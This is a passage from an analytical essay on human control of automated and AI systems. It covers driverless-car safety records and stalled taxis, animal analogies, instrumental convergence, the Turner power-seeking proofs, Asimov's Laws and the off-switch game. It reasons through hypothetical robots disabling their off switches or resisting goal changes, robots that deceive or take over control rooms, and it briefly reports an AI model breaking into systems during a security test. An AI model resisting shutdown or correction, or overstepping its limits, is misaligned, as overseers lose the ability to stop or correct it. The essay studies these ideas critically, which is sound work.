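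Bainbridge's argument partly supports the claim that giving a machine more autonomy reduces human control, but for a different reason than in the old argument. People gradually lose the ability to use the controls, even though the controls are still there and the machine does not resist. Simulator practice can restore much of that ability.

### A loose rein and a tight rein

One proposed remedy is to make an automated vehicle behave towards its driver roughly as a horse does towards its rider. Flemisch, Adams and colleagues suggested this in *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (2003), a report for NASA. A horse will not normally walk into a tree, even if the rider is looking the other way. The rider feels what the horse is about to do, and can take more or less control by shortening or lengthening the reins.

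Later designs built this into a control stick that pushes back against the driver's hand. On a tight rein, the driver does most of the steering and the automation helps by pushing lightly on the stick. On a loose rein, the automation does most of the steering, but the driver keeps a hand on the stick, feels each turn as it begins and can correct it with a nudge. Either the driver or the automation can tighten or loosen the rein. The driver never lets go completely, so there is no single moment of handover, and she keeps some of the practice that Bainbridge's operators lost.

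*Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* describes prototypes of this design, called H-Mode, and presents pilot data. It compares H-Mode with a rival design, Conduct-by-Wire, in which the driver picks a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and the car carries it out. Pilot data can help engineers find out whether drivers understand the reins, but establishing whether the design prevents crashes would take a comparison over millions of miles. A driver on a loose rein for an hour may stop paying attention, as a rider may doze on a quiet horse.

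### How often driverless taxis crash

Level 4 taxis avoid the handover because nobody on board has to drive. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has the best-documented fleet because it is the only operator that publishes its full mileage.

The most useful outside analysis is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS. It covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. In those years companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the federal regulator, while people often failed to report real crashes to anyone. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars, and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them to the police. For comparison they used police-reported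 crashes by human drivers in the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways because the driverless Waymos did not use them.

Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles over about 222 billion miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had driven too little there for the figure to mean much. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

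Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence of safety. At the human rate of about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, only about one would be expected in 50 million miles. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it is not necessarily as safe as a careful driver.

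The newest figures are Waymo's own and cover 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, now including Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, which is about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes the list of crashes so that others can check its work.

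Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with people driving recent cars with modern safety aids. Three methods with different weaknesses therefore suggest that driverless cars are safer than human drivers, at least for this company in these cities.

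Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied what kinds of crashes driverless cars have, not how often they crash. Using federal reports from every American operator, he compared crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the other vehicle about once for every eight times it was hit. In sideswipes and crashes at junctions, but not in rear-end crashes, the driverless car was unusually likely to be standing still. In sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way, 65% of the driverless cars were stationary at impact, compared with 6% of human-driven ones.

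### Cars that stopped and stayed

A car that stops when in doubt seldom hits anyone, but it may block traffic. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymos stopped and backed up at intersections. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports a city hearing at which Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of emergency management, said police had to help clear the cars from at least four intersections. One of her staff called the company and spent nearly an hour on hold. In Austin, a Waymo stopped across a street and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, so the ambulance driver had to reverse and take another route.

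Similar cases continued in 2026. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, reports that about a dozen Waymos got stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco, some with flat batteries, and that tow trucks removed several. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move* gives one driver's account of sitting behind two Waymos at a junction for 50 minutes. She finally called the police because the cars had no driver to talk to. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company expands, its cars keep meeting situations they are not equipped to handle.

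Some people can direct a stopped Waymo, but most people standing next to it cannot. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants in the United States and the Philippines advise the cars without driving them. In August 2025 a car stopped near a roadside fire by a highway in Redwood City, and remote advice failed to get it moving. About half an hour after the call, a highway patrol officer drove it to a car park himself. Emergency workers, unlike other drivers, can switch off the automation and drive a car manually. Waymo says emergency workers asked for this feature.

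A human taxi driver would have been easier to move. A police officer could wave her on, or knock on the window and explain that an ambulance is coming. She has far more of a will than a Waymo and could refuse, but she understands what the officer wants and why it matters. On these occasions people lost control because the machine understood too little, and neither premise 2 nor premise 3 describes that kind of failure.

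### Safe but hard to direct

Crash statistics measure safety, meaning how rarely people get hurt, but not controllability, meaning how reliably someone can bring the machine into the state she wants. A Waymo that sits at a dark traffic light for an hour adds no miles and usually no crashes, so the San Francisco power cut hardly shows in the company's crash record. That record also leaves out the harm from a late ambulance. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that the cars may well reduce many of the risks of human driving but also disrupt emergency work.

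More human control can also make the street less safe, as it does when a drunk person drives. Blasting News mentions a case under federal investigation in which a remote assistant told a Waymo to go past a school bus with its warning lights flashing. The car obeyed, which was dangerous.

Stopping can also do harm. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over to the side of the road. Pulling over is normally cautious, and the car in Yampolskiy's example does something similar when it stops at the first safe place. But the taxi did not detect the woman underneath it. Cruise ended its driverless service that month.

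A city that wants driverless cars to be both safe and easy to control has to set separate requirements for each. Besides a low crash rate, it could require that the company answer police calls within a minute, or that any officer be able to move a stalled car. Neither of these police requirements would obviously cause more crashes. Other choices involve a trade-off, such as an outside switch that any passer-by could use. It would help a driver stuck behind a stalled taxi, but it would also let strangers stop a taxi with a frightened passenger inside.

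### A narrow goal

Driverless cars have taken steering away from the passenger, and people on the street have less control over a stalled one than over a stalled car with a driver. But the passenger, not the car, still chooses the destination, and Waymo can change the whole fleet's software or call every car back to its depot.

This is weak evidence about a machine with open-ended goals, which it could pursue in countless ways and never finish, such as making a company as profitable as possible. A driverless taxi's task is short and ends at the kerb. The car works only in places its makers have mapped and tested. It can steer, brake, accelerate, signal and request advice, but it cannot hire a lawyer or copy itself to another computer. When an officer switches off the automation, the car cannot prevent it, and nothing in these cases suggests that it considers whether to try.

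Waymo's good record gives little reason to expect that a machine with wider goals and more ways to act would be as easy to stop, and the times its cars have stalled are not evidence that such a machine would rebel. The method behind that record would also be hard to apply to such a machine. Waymo's cars repeat the same kind of trip millions of times, and when one fails, it is usually on a street where people see it and call the police. A machine told to raise a company's profits might do something new each week, with nobody close enough to notice when it went wrong.

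## Does greater intelligence bring resistance to control?

Every working animal has had a weaker mind than its keeper, and a driverless taxi has only a short, narrow task. Horses and taxis are therefore little evidence for or against premise 2 of the old argument, that intelligence gives a machine aims of its own, or premise 4, that people could not tame a mind as strong as theirs. Several writers have looked for comparisons in which people are less intelligent than the other side. Such a comparison is good evidence only if the feature the two cases share causes the outcome.

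### Horses, gorillas, owls and tigers

In *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler predicted that man would eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He described machines as a new kingdom of life that develops through usefulness to people, as animals develop through natural selection. The watch, for example, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which Butler thought would do for machines what intellect had done for people.

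Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. But he already saw slavery in the growing number of people who spent their lives tending machines. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if people found this impossible, it would prove they were already slaves.

People control horses by breeding from the docile ones, fitting bits and supplying the food. Butler's machines do none of this to people. They have no wants, and people choose which of them to develop, so people are still in the breeder's position. Butler's point about dependence is better, because a city that cannot do without its water pumps has lost some control over them. But the pumps are not intelligent, so intelligence did not cause the loss.

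Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would become more intelligent than people and that a machine takeover was then all but inevitable. He expected businesses to keep automating to save money, and arms races to push armies to give their weapons more autonomy. He thought machines that could modify themselves might start with no wish to take over, but any that began to develop a "will to survive" would be more likely to resist being turned off.

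That last step relies on selection. If machines vary and multiply, the ones that are hardest to switch off will tend to remain, whether or not they are clever. Bacteria, which have no minds, have become resistant to antibiotics this way. Warwick's mechanism could work, but only if people allow machines to vary and spread. Two reviewers also pointed out that people could use other machines against any that rebelled.

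The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that if gorillas had accidentally created human beings, they would probably now wish they hadn't. The example is meant to show that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one that bears it no malice. Human intelligence is part of the cause, since it gave people guns and chainsaws, which gorillas could not have invented. But how people used this power depended on what they wanted. They harmed gorillas because they wanted land, timber and meat, and those wants came from human evolution, which gorillas did not control. Mountain gorillas have recovered to more than 1,000 because people decided to protect them.

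The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) with an unfinished fable. Some sparrows decide that an owl could help them build nests and guard them against the cat. One sparrow suggests that they first learn how to tame an owl. The others answer that finding an owl's egg will be hard enough, and most of them fly off to look for one. The fable supports the sensible advice to learn how to control a helper before acquiring it. But it gives no reason to expect a clever helper to be dangerous, because owls threaten sparrows as predators, regardless of their intelligence.

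Geoffrey Hinton, who won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has compared AI to a tiger cub. He said in 2025 that the owners of a cute cub should worry unless they can be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. A tiger is less intelligent than its owner, so the comparison does not show how greater intelligence affects control. A grown tiger is dangerous because it is a very strong predator and, unlike Belyaev's foxes, has not been bred for tameness. The comparison better illustrates the problem of timing, since owners who have never been bitten by a cub have learned little about living with an adult tiger.

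In August 2025, Hinton offered a more hopeful comparison. He said the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, and he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. The comparison correctly attributes the baby's control to what the mother cares about. She gets up at three in the morning because she cares about her baby and cannot bear the crying, although she is intelligent enough to refuse. She is a counterexample to premise 4, because her strong mind does not make her unmanageable.

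However, a baby controls very little. It can summon its mother, but she decides what it eats and whether it is vaccinated, and it cannot correct her if she is wrong. A machine with maternal instincts might keep people safe but leave them with about as little control as a baby has. A hospital manager has more control than a baby does, since he can direct surgeons who are cleverer than he is, but the difference in intelligence between them is small.

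### Why a robot might disable its own switch

The wants of people, owls and mothers all come from evolution. A machine need not have any of them, so premise 2 needs another reason why a machine would resist control. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered one in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and Bostrom developed it into two theses in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, which help with almost any other goal. The usual examples are staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, gaining resources and becoming more intelligent.

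Russell's example is a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch.

Suppose that success is worth 1 to the robot and failure 0. If it stays on, it succeeds with probability 0.9, but there is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It could disable the switch first, which would cost it 0.05 in lost time. It can expect:

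- **If it leaves the switch alone:** 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- **If it disables the switch:** 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85

The robot does better by disabling the switch. With these figures, it would do so whenever the chance of being switched off was above about 5.6% (0.05 ÷ 0.9).

The robot's only final goal is the one its owner gave it, and it does not fear death or want freedom. It needs intelligence to know that it has a switch, what the switch does and how to disable it. A simpler robot with the same goal would leave the switch alone because it would not know these things. The example therefore supports a modest version of premise 2. Intelligence lets the robot discover that staying on serves the goal it already has, without giving it a new final goal. The robot then wants to stay on when its owner wants it off, and so has a will of its own.

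The calculation assumes that the robot values nothing its owner wants except coffee, and that it does not treat her reaching for the switch as a sign that it is doing something wrong. Some proposed designs would change one or both of these features. The calculation also assumes that promoting a goal means raising the expected value of the result. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs some account of what it is to promote a goal, and philosophers have more than one.

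### What Turner and colleagues proved

The coffee robot has one goal, but the instrumental convergence thesis covers a wide range of goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of the thesis mathematically. They used Markov decision processes, simplified worlds in which an agent moves from state to state and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state carries a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible over time.

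A robot in a corridor could shut itself down for ever, or go into one of three rooms and stay there for ever. A designer gives these four final states the rewards 9, 4, 2 and 1 in some order, which she can do in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. The shutdown state gets the 9 in only 6 of them, so in the other 18 a robot that cares about the long run does best by staying on. The same is true of any four different rewards.

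This is roughly what Turner and colleagues mean when they say that "most" reward functions favour staying on. They count the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards among the states. They prove that if the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, then under certain conditions at least as many of these rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. An agent that shuts down usually has only one option, to remain shut down, while an agent that stays on can usually reach many states.

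They also defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For an agent in state s, the formula is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the present state, and V* is the most reward the agent can collect from there on. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. The corridor has a power of 4/5, because the robot can choose the best of four final states (the three rooms and shutdown), and the highest of four such rewards averages 4/5.

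The video game *Pac-Man* is a larger example. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on its final screen for ever, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other states. Under most reward functions, the best strategy is therefore to avoid the ghosts, even though few of these functions resemble the game's real scoring.

The proof applies to worlds with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see everything and always acts optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are not like this and that trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to many kinds of agents that are not optimal. In the first paper, Turner and colleagues only conjectured that power-seeking agents would also take resources from others, and they did not yet know when power-seeking in their sense would disempower anyone else.

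The theorem is also limited because it counts all swaps equally. The paper accepts that designers usually try to choose good rewards. The theorem shows that a designer who picked rewards without thinking about shutdown would probably give her robot a reason to avoid it.

### Does intelligence include a wish to dominate?

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, but "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argues that humans both reason and want to beat rivals and amass resources because both traits are products of natural selection, which is competitive, and that designers need not build that desire into a machine.

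Belyaev's tame and aggressive foxes support Pinker on this point, since selection made them different and intelligence probably did not.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019). They argued that intelligence by itself does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do, and that a machine would have such a drive only if its makers gave it one. People tend to assume that intelligence and the drive to dominate go together, they argued, because intelligence helped our ancestors win social dominance.

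Russell replied to LeCun in an online debate that year with a version of the coffee robot. If a person might switch the robot off and the robot can prevent this, the best plan for fetching coffee includes preventing it. The robot needs no emotions or survival instinct. This answers the evolutionary argument well, because the calculation with 0.72 and 0.85 did not involve dominance.

LeCun also answered that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Suppose a designer penalizes the robot an extra 0.2 for disabling the switch, and the chances and other penalties stay the same.

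| Value of the task to the robot | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a cup of coffee) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 100 (a much more valuable task) | 72 | 89.75 |

LeCun is right about the coffee, because the penalty makes the robot leave the switch alone, but the same penalty is far too small for the larger task. A designer could make the penalty grow with the task or forbid the robot to touch the switch. She would also have to anticipate less direct methods, such as locking the door to the switch room. Whether safeguards work depends on how strongly the machine is rewarded for finishing and how many ways round them it can find.

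Pinker also rejects scenarios in which a machine causes disaster by taking its instructions too literally. In the best-known one, an AI whose goal is to make paper clips turns everything it can reach into paper clips, including people. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they assume that people are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. They also assume that the AI can rewire brains but cannot understand a simple request. In his view, interpreting what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence.

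The reply to Pinker is that a machine might fully understand what people want and still not want it, just as a confidence trickster understands his victim's wishes better than most people do without sharing them. Pinker himself distinguishes being smart from wanting something, and by the same distinction a smart machine need not want to be helpful. His point about testing is stronger, provided that a machine's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour outside them.

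Pinker adds that intelligence does not solve every problem. Machines have to learn about the world one area at a time, no faster than events happen, and an AI that tried to seize power would need people to build its processors and supply its electricity. These are good reasons to expect people to have the time and means to respond. He also wrote that AI systems could not do abstract or step-by-step reasoning and that none had made a move against its makers. Those remarks are out of date. AI systems now do a great deal of such reasoning, and the second remark is harder to rely on after the OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a security test.

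### A machine with random desires

If neither evolution nor a careful designer chose a machine's final goals, would it still tend to resist control? J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to investigate this. He imagines a superintelligent machine called Sia, picks her desires at random, and asks which choices rationality would favour. He finds three biases:

- towards choices that leave less to chance
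- towards keeping her desires as they are
- towards choices that give her more choices later on

These are tendencies rather than rules, and they can conflict. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion of a draft of his paper, Gallow says that an early action that opens up more choices has an advantage because more plans begin with it. But those plans are also less predictable, which counts against it. He does not know which bias would be stronger in a given case.

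*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* argues that even if power is useful for many goals, agents with those goals will not necessarily pursue it. A large boat would be useful to someone who likes fishing, travel and parties, but he may not buy one because of the price.

One objection to Gallow's approach concerns long plans. Suppose Sia can either make a million small changes to the world, or first improve her technology and then make 999,999 larger ones. If her desires are random, any one plan of the first kind may be as likely to suit her as any one of the second. But if better technology lets her reach many more outcomes, there are more plans of the second kind, so her favourite plan will more often be among them. Predicting whether she will improve her technology therefore requires comparing the two groups of plans.

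*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies differently. It treats the human power to override a machine as a disadvantage to the machine whatever its goals are, and claims to derive this without assuming any distribution of goals. If that is right, Gallow's worry about how to pick random desires does not affect the argument. But the paper concedes that it does not settle how large the disadvantage is. A machine that would gain very little by escaping human override might not try to.

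Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more general partial defence. He assumes that an agent maximises its expected utility, the average value it places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A machine that stays on can act, or it can do nothing, which would probably leave the world much as if the machine were off. Staying on therefore gives it every result it could get by being off, and others. Tarsney proves that when one set of results contains another in this way, a machine with random goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set.

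But real choices rarely have this form, because gaining some options usually means losing others. Here is an example from Tarsney, restated with drinks. Lever A gives a robot tea with probability 1/2, coffee with probability 1/3 and a spill with probability 1/6. Lever B lets it choose between two gambles. One has the same chances as lever A with tea and coffee swapped. The other gives coffee with probability 2/3, tea with probability 1/6 and a spill with probability 1/6. Lever B offers more choice, but robots that prefer tea to coffee all pull A, and those that prefer coffee all pull B. If desires are random, a robot is equally likely to pull either lever. The extra gamble doesn't change this, because it appeals only to robots that would have pulled B anyway.

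Tarsney concludes that the claim about power is partly true but may not help much with prediction. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let them bring about almost any outcome and so would serve almost any goal. This is one way greater intelligence could increase resistance, since a weak machine that resists its owner will usually lose, while a much stronger one might gain a great deal.

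### Changing one's goals

Gallow's second bias matters for control because a machine that protects its goals would resist retraining as well as shutdown. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rational agents tend to protect their goals. Suppose the coffee robot can press a button that will make it want to fetch tea instead. If it presses the button, it will then want tea and fetch it. The argument is that the robot does not fail to take the means to its goal of fetching coffee, because it no longer has that goal once the button is pressed.

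One reply is that the robot can look ahead. When it decides whether to press the button, it still wants coffee and can predict that pressing will lead to tea, so pressing is a poor way to get what it wants. This reply works well for a robot that cares about what happens later and plans for it, but it is weaker for a system that works only on the current request, since such a system may not care whether a future version of itself fetches anything.

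### Why most people do not rob banks

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals. He separates this from two stronger claims:

- **Goal realisation:** certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
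- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, with catastrophic results.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who predicts that a machine would take power from humanity has to show both that power would be useful to it and that it would care too little about the consequences.

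He also criticises the proof by Turner and colleagues. In the example with three rooms, shutdown was best in only a quarter of cases because it was one of four final states. Thorstad suggests replacing the shutdown state with a harmless network called Dreamland, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland had 100 states in which the robot did nothing but count sheep, there would be 103 final states, and the best one would be in Dreamland in about 97% of the possible arrangements. If real machines would behave as the proof implies, designers can solve the problem by offering them Dreamland. But counting states does not predict what a sensible machine would do if it would see that Dreamland is hardly different from being switched off.

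Defenders of the instrumental argument can accept this and return to the coffee robot. Its goal is to get coffee, and Dreamland has none, so adding more sheep would not make Dreamland a better option for it. The robot's calculation uses one known goal and does not count states. But then defenders have to argue that machines will have goals like the robot's, and they can no longer appeal to what most goals favour.

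Thorstad next disputes the idea that a machine would need luck to end up with decent values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he would rob her if someone swapped these values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more ways to rearrange his values, most of which favour a crime. But this does not make him more likely to commit one, because his character was not formed by rearranging values at random. Likewise, a machine with some capacity to learn values, trained in reasonably well-chosen conditions, need not be lucky to acquire decent ones.

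Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it began to collect keys for their own sake, and when there were plenty of keys it ignored the chests. But that agent was a very simple system. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and explained why this would be wrong.

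That answer shows that a language model can recognise a terrible means to a good end. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do when it has tools, a long task and an obstacle in its way. People also tend to describe their own behaviour as better than it is, and models learn to write largely from human writing. To find out how models behave, researchers have to put them in such situations and watch, as they do in experiments with shutdown instructions.

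Thorstad also attacks a much stronger conclusion than the old argument has to establish. He objects that Turner and colleagues argue that machines would avoid shutdown, when they should be arguing that machines would pursue power catastrophically. This is a fair objection to an argument that machines will cause human extinction. But people lose control of a machine as soon as they can no longer direct, correct or stop it, even if its only goal is to make coffee.

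### One goal or many

The two sides agree about more than they seem to. Russell does not think that machines will be evil or will develop a wish to dominate by themselves, and Thorstad and Gallow do not deny that staying switched on can be useful to a machine. They disagree about how single-mindedly a trained system will pursue its goals. The coffee robot cares only about coffee, while Thorstad's reluctant bank robber cares about many things, most of which keep him from robbing the bank.

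*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that scenarios of instrumental convergence usually assume a single optimiser with one overriding goal from which all its other goals follow. Evolved agents such as humans, by contrast, do not have a single utility function, and their values do not sit in a separate part of the brain. A hungry man may stop to help a child who has fallen over without first working out whether helping will get him more food.

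Engineers made today's systems by adjusting an enormous number of weights until the systems behaved well in training. The systems did not evolve, and engineers did not write a single goal into them. Turner himself has since rejected the assumption that reward specifies what a trained system wants. Reward changes a system during training, and a system that earned a lot of reward for fetching coffee may have acquired a desire for coffee, a habit of following instructions, or a mixture of such things. Tarsney calls the claim that agents maximise expected utility a substantive assumption, and he doubts the usual argument that enough training would make any agent do so.

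Developers have strong commercial reasons to make systems more persistent. A customer who asks an AI agent to repair a large program does not want it to stop at the first error message. Training that rewards a system for getting past obstacles could also teach it to treat a shutdown instruction as one more obstacle. This could happen without anyone intending it and without the system having a general plan to gain power.

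A system can also resist without being completely single-minded. The robot in the table had a scruple worth 0.2 against disabling its switch, which was enough to stop it from doing so for a cup of coffee. With the other figures unchanged, it would disable the switch for a task worth more than about 1.4 times as much as the coffee. Similarly, a person who would never rob a bank to get rich might do it to pay for his daughter's operation. Whether a machine resists therefore depends on how its other values compare with its task when the stakes are high.

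Whether a machine would resist control depends on what it wants, not only on how intelligent it is. A more intelligent machine would be better at finding ways round its off switch, so it would be harder to stop if it wanted to avoid shutdown. But it would also better understand why people want the switch to work, and if it cared about that, it could help them keep it working.

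## Can control be designed in?

The main objection to the old argument is that engineers decide how to build a machine, whereas nobody chose what horses want. On this view, if a machine's aims might cause trouble, its makers can give it other aims, and they would not have to tame a machine that wants to accept correction.

The objection assumes that the makers know which aims would keep the machine under control and can give it those aims. Novelists and mathematicians have worked mostly on choosing the aims. Companies that train language models also have to instil them in the models.

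### Asimov's Laws as safety features

Asimov thought that engineers would build safety into robots, just as a knife has a handle so that its user doesn't get cut. He was tired of stories in which robots destroyed their makers, and wrote that his own robots were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers".

Isaac Asimov's safety feature was the Three Laws, which rank human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's survival. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or to stand by while they come to harm. In the stories, the Laws are built into the circuits of the robot's brain, so it should never think of breaking them.

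Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats the stories as a thought experiment about what would happen if engineers succeeded in building such rules in. Clarke, an information technology consultant, collects many cases in which the results are bad:

- A robot receives a weak order to approach something dangerous. The danger repels it more strongly as it gets closer, until the repulsion balances the order, and it walks round in a circle at that distance.
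- A mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear, because the truth would hurt them.
- One robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and another serves it. The drinker dies, although neither robot knew that it was helping to poison anyone.
- A robot can hold an energy beam steadier than people can, so it keeps them out of the control room for safety's sake.

The robot with the energy beam has taken control from people by following its rules. Because the First Law outranks the Second, a robot may disobey whenever it judges that obedience would do harm. Reversing the order would not help much, since the robot would then obey an order to kill.

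Asimov later added a Zeroth Law, which puts humanity above any individual. The robots in the novels formulate this law themselves, and Clarke observes that it makes them more paternalistic. A robot can see that a person has a broken arm, but it has to guess what would injure humanity, and people who disagree with its guess have no higher law to appeal to.

Clarke concludes that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. Fiction is poor evidence for such a general claim, because Asimov needed the Laws to go wrong and was pleased that their ambiguity kept supplying plots. Some of the faults are easy to repair. For example, a robot stuck between two equally strong demands could pick one at random, as Asimov's later robots do. But such repairs add up, and Clarke did not expect even his own extended set of seven laws to work every time.

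Clarke also points out that values change. If engineers had built the values of 1990 into every robot, a later generation might want to replace those values and find their effects scattered throughout the machine. Clarke thinks old robots would resist destruction under the Third Law, though by his own reading an order to be dismantled normally outranks that law. His worry about outdated values does not depend on whether the robots would resist. If makers can correct a machine later, they do not have to get its values right the first time.

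### A robot that is unsure what its owner wants

Asimov's robots know their rules for certain. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) suggests a robot would be easier to correct if it did not know exactly what it was supposed to achieve. The robot in the paper aims only to give a particular person what she wants, and it has to work out what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait, which gives her the chance to switch the robot off.

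Suppose a gardening robot must decide whether to cut down a tree. Cutting it down is worth +10 if the owner wants the tree gone and −10 if she loves it. The robot estimates a 0.7 probability that she wants it gone.

- **Acting at once:** 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Waiting, if she always judges correctly:** 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The gardening robot does best by waiting. For the coffee robot, being switched off was simply a failure, but for the gardening robot it is also a sign that the tree should stay. Waiting is best only because her decision depends on what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to act.

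People also make mistakes, so suppose she decides wrongly with probability e, whichever decision is right. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.3.

The same calculation works for other degrees of confidence:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate below which waiting is better |
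|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | None |

In this example, the robot defers only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring, and loses if the person might stop it by mistake.

Real people are less likely to make a mistake when a lot is at stake, so a fixed error rate is rather harsh on them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this, and for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve. The robot's incentive to wait is then:

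Δ = σ² × D − |μ| × C

Here μ is the value the robot expects the action to have, and σ² measures the robot's uncertainty about that value. D is how sharply the person becomes more willing to allow the action as it gets better for her, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random.

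### What uncertainty cannot do

A designer cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A gardening robot that had no idea what its owner liked would have to ask her before doing anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excessive uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the designer's task as finding a fine balance. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), if the person is not perfectly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. The paper therefore warns against building AI on models that ignore their own uncertainty.

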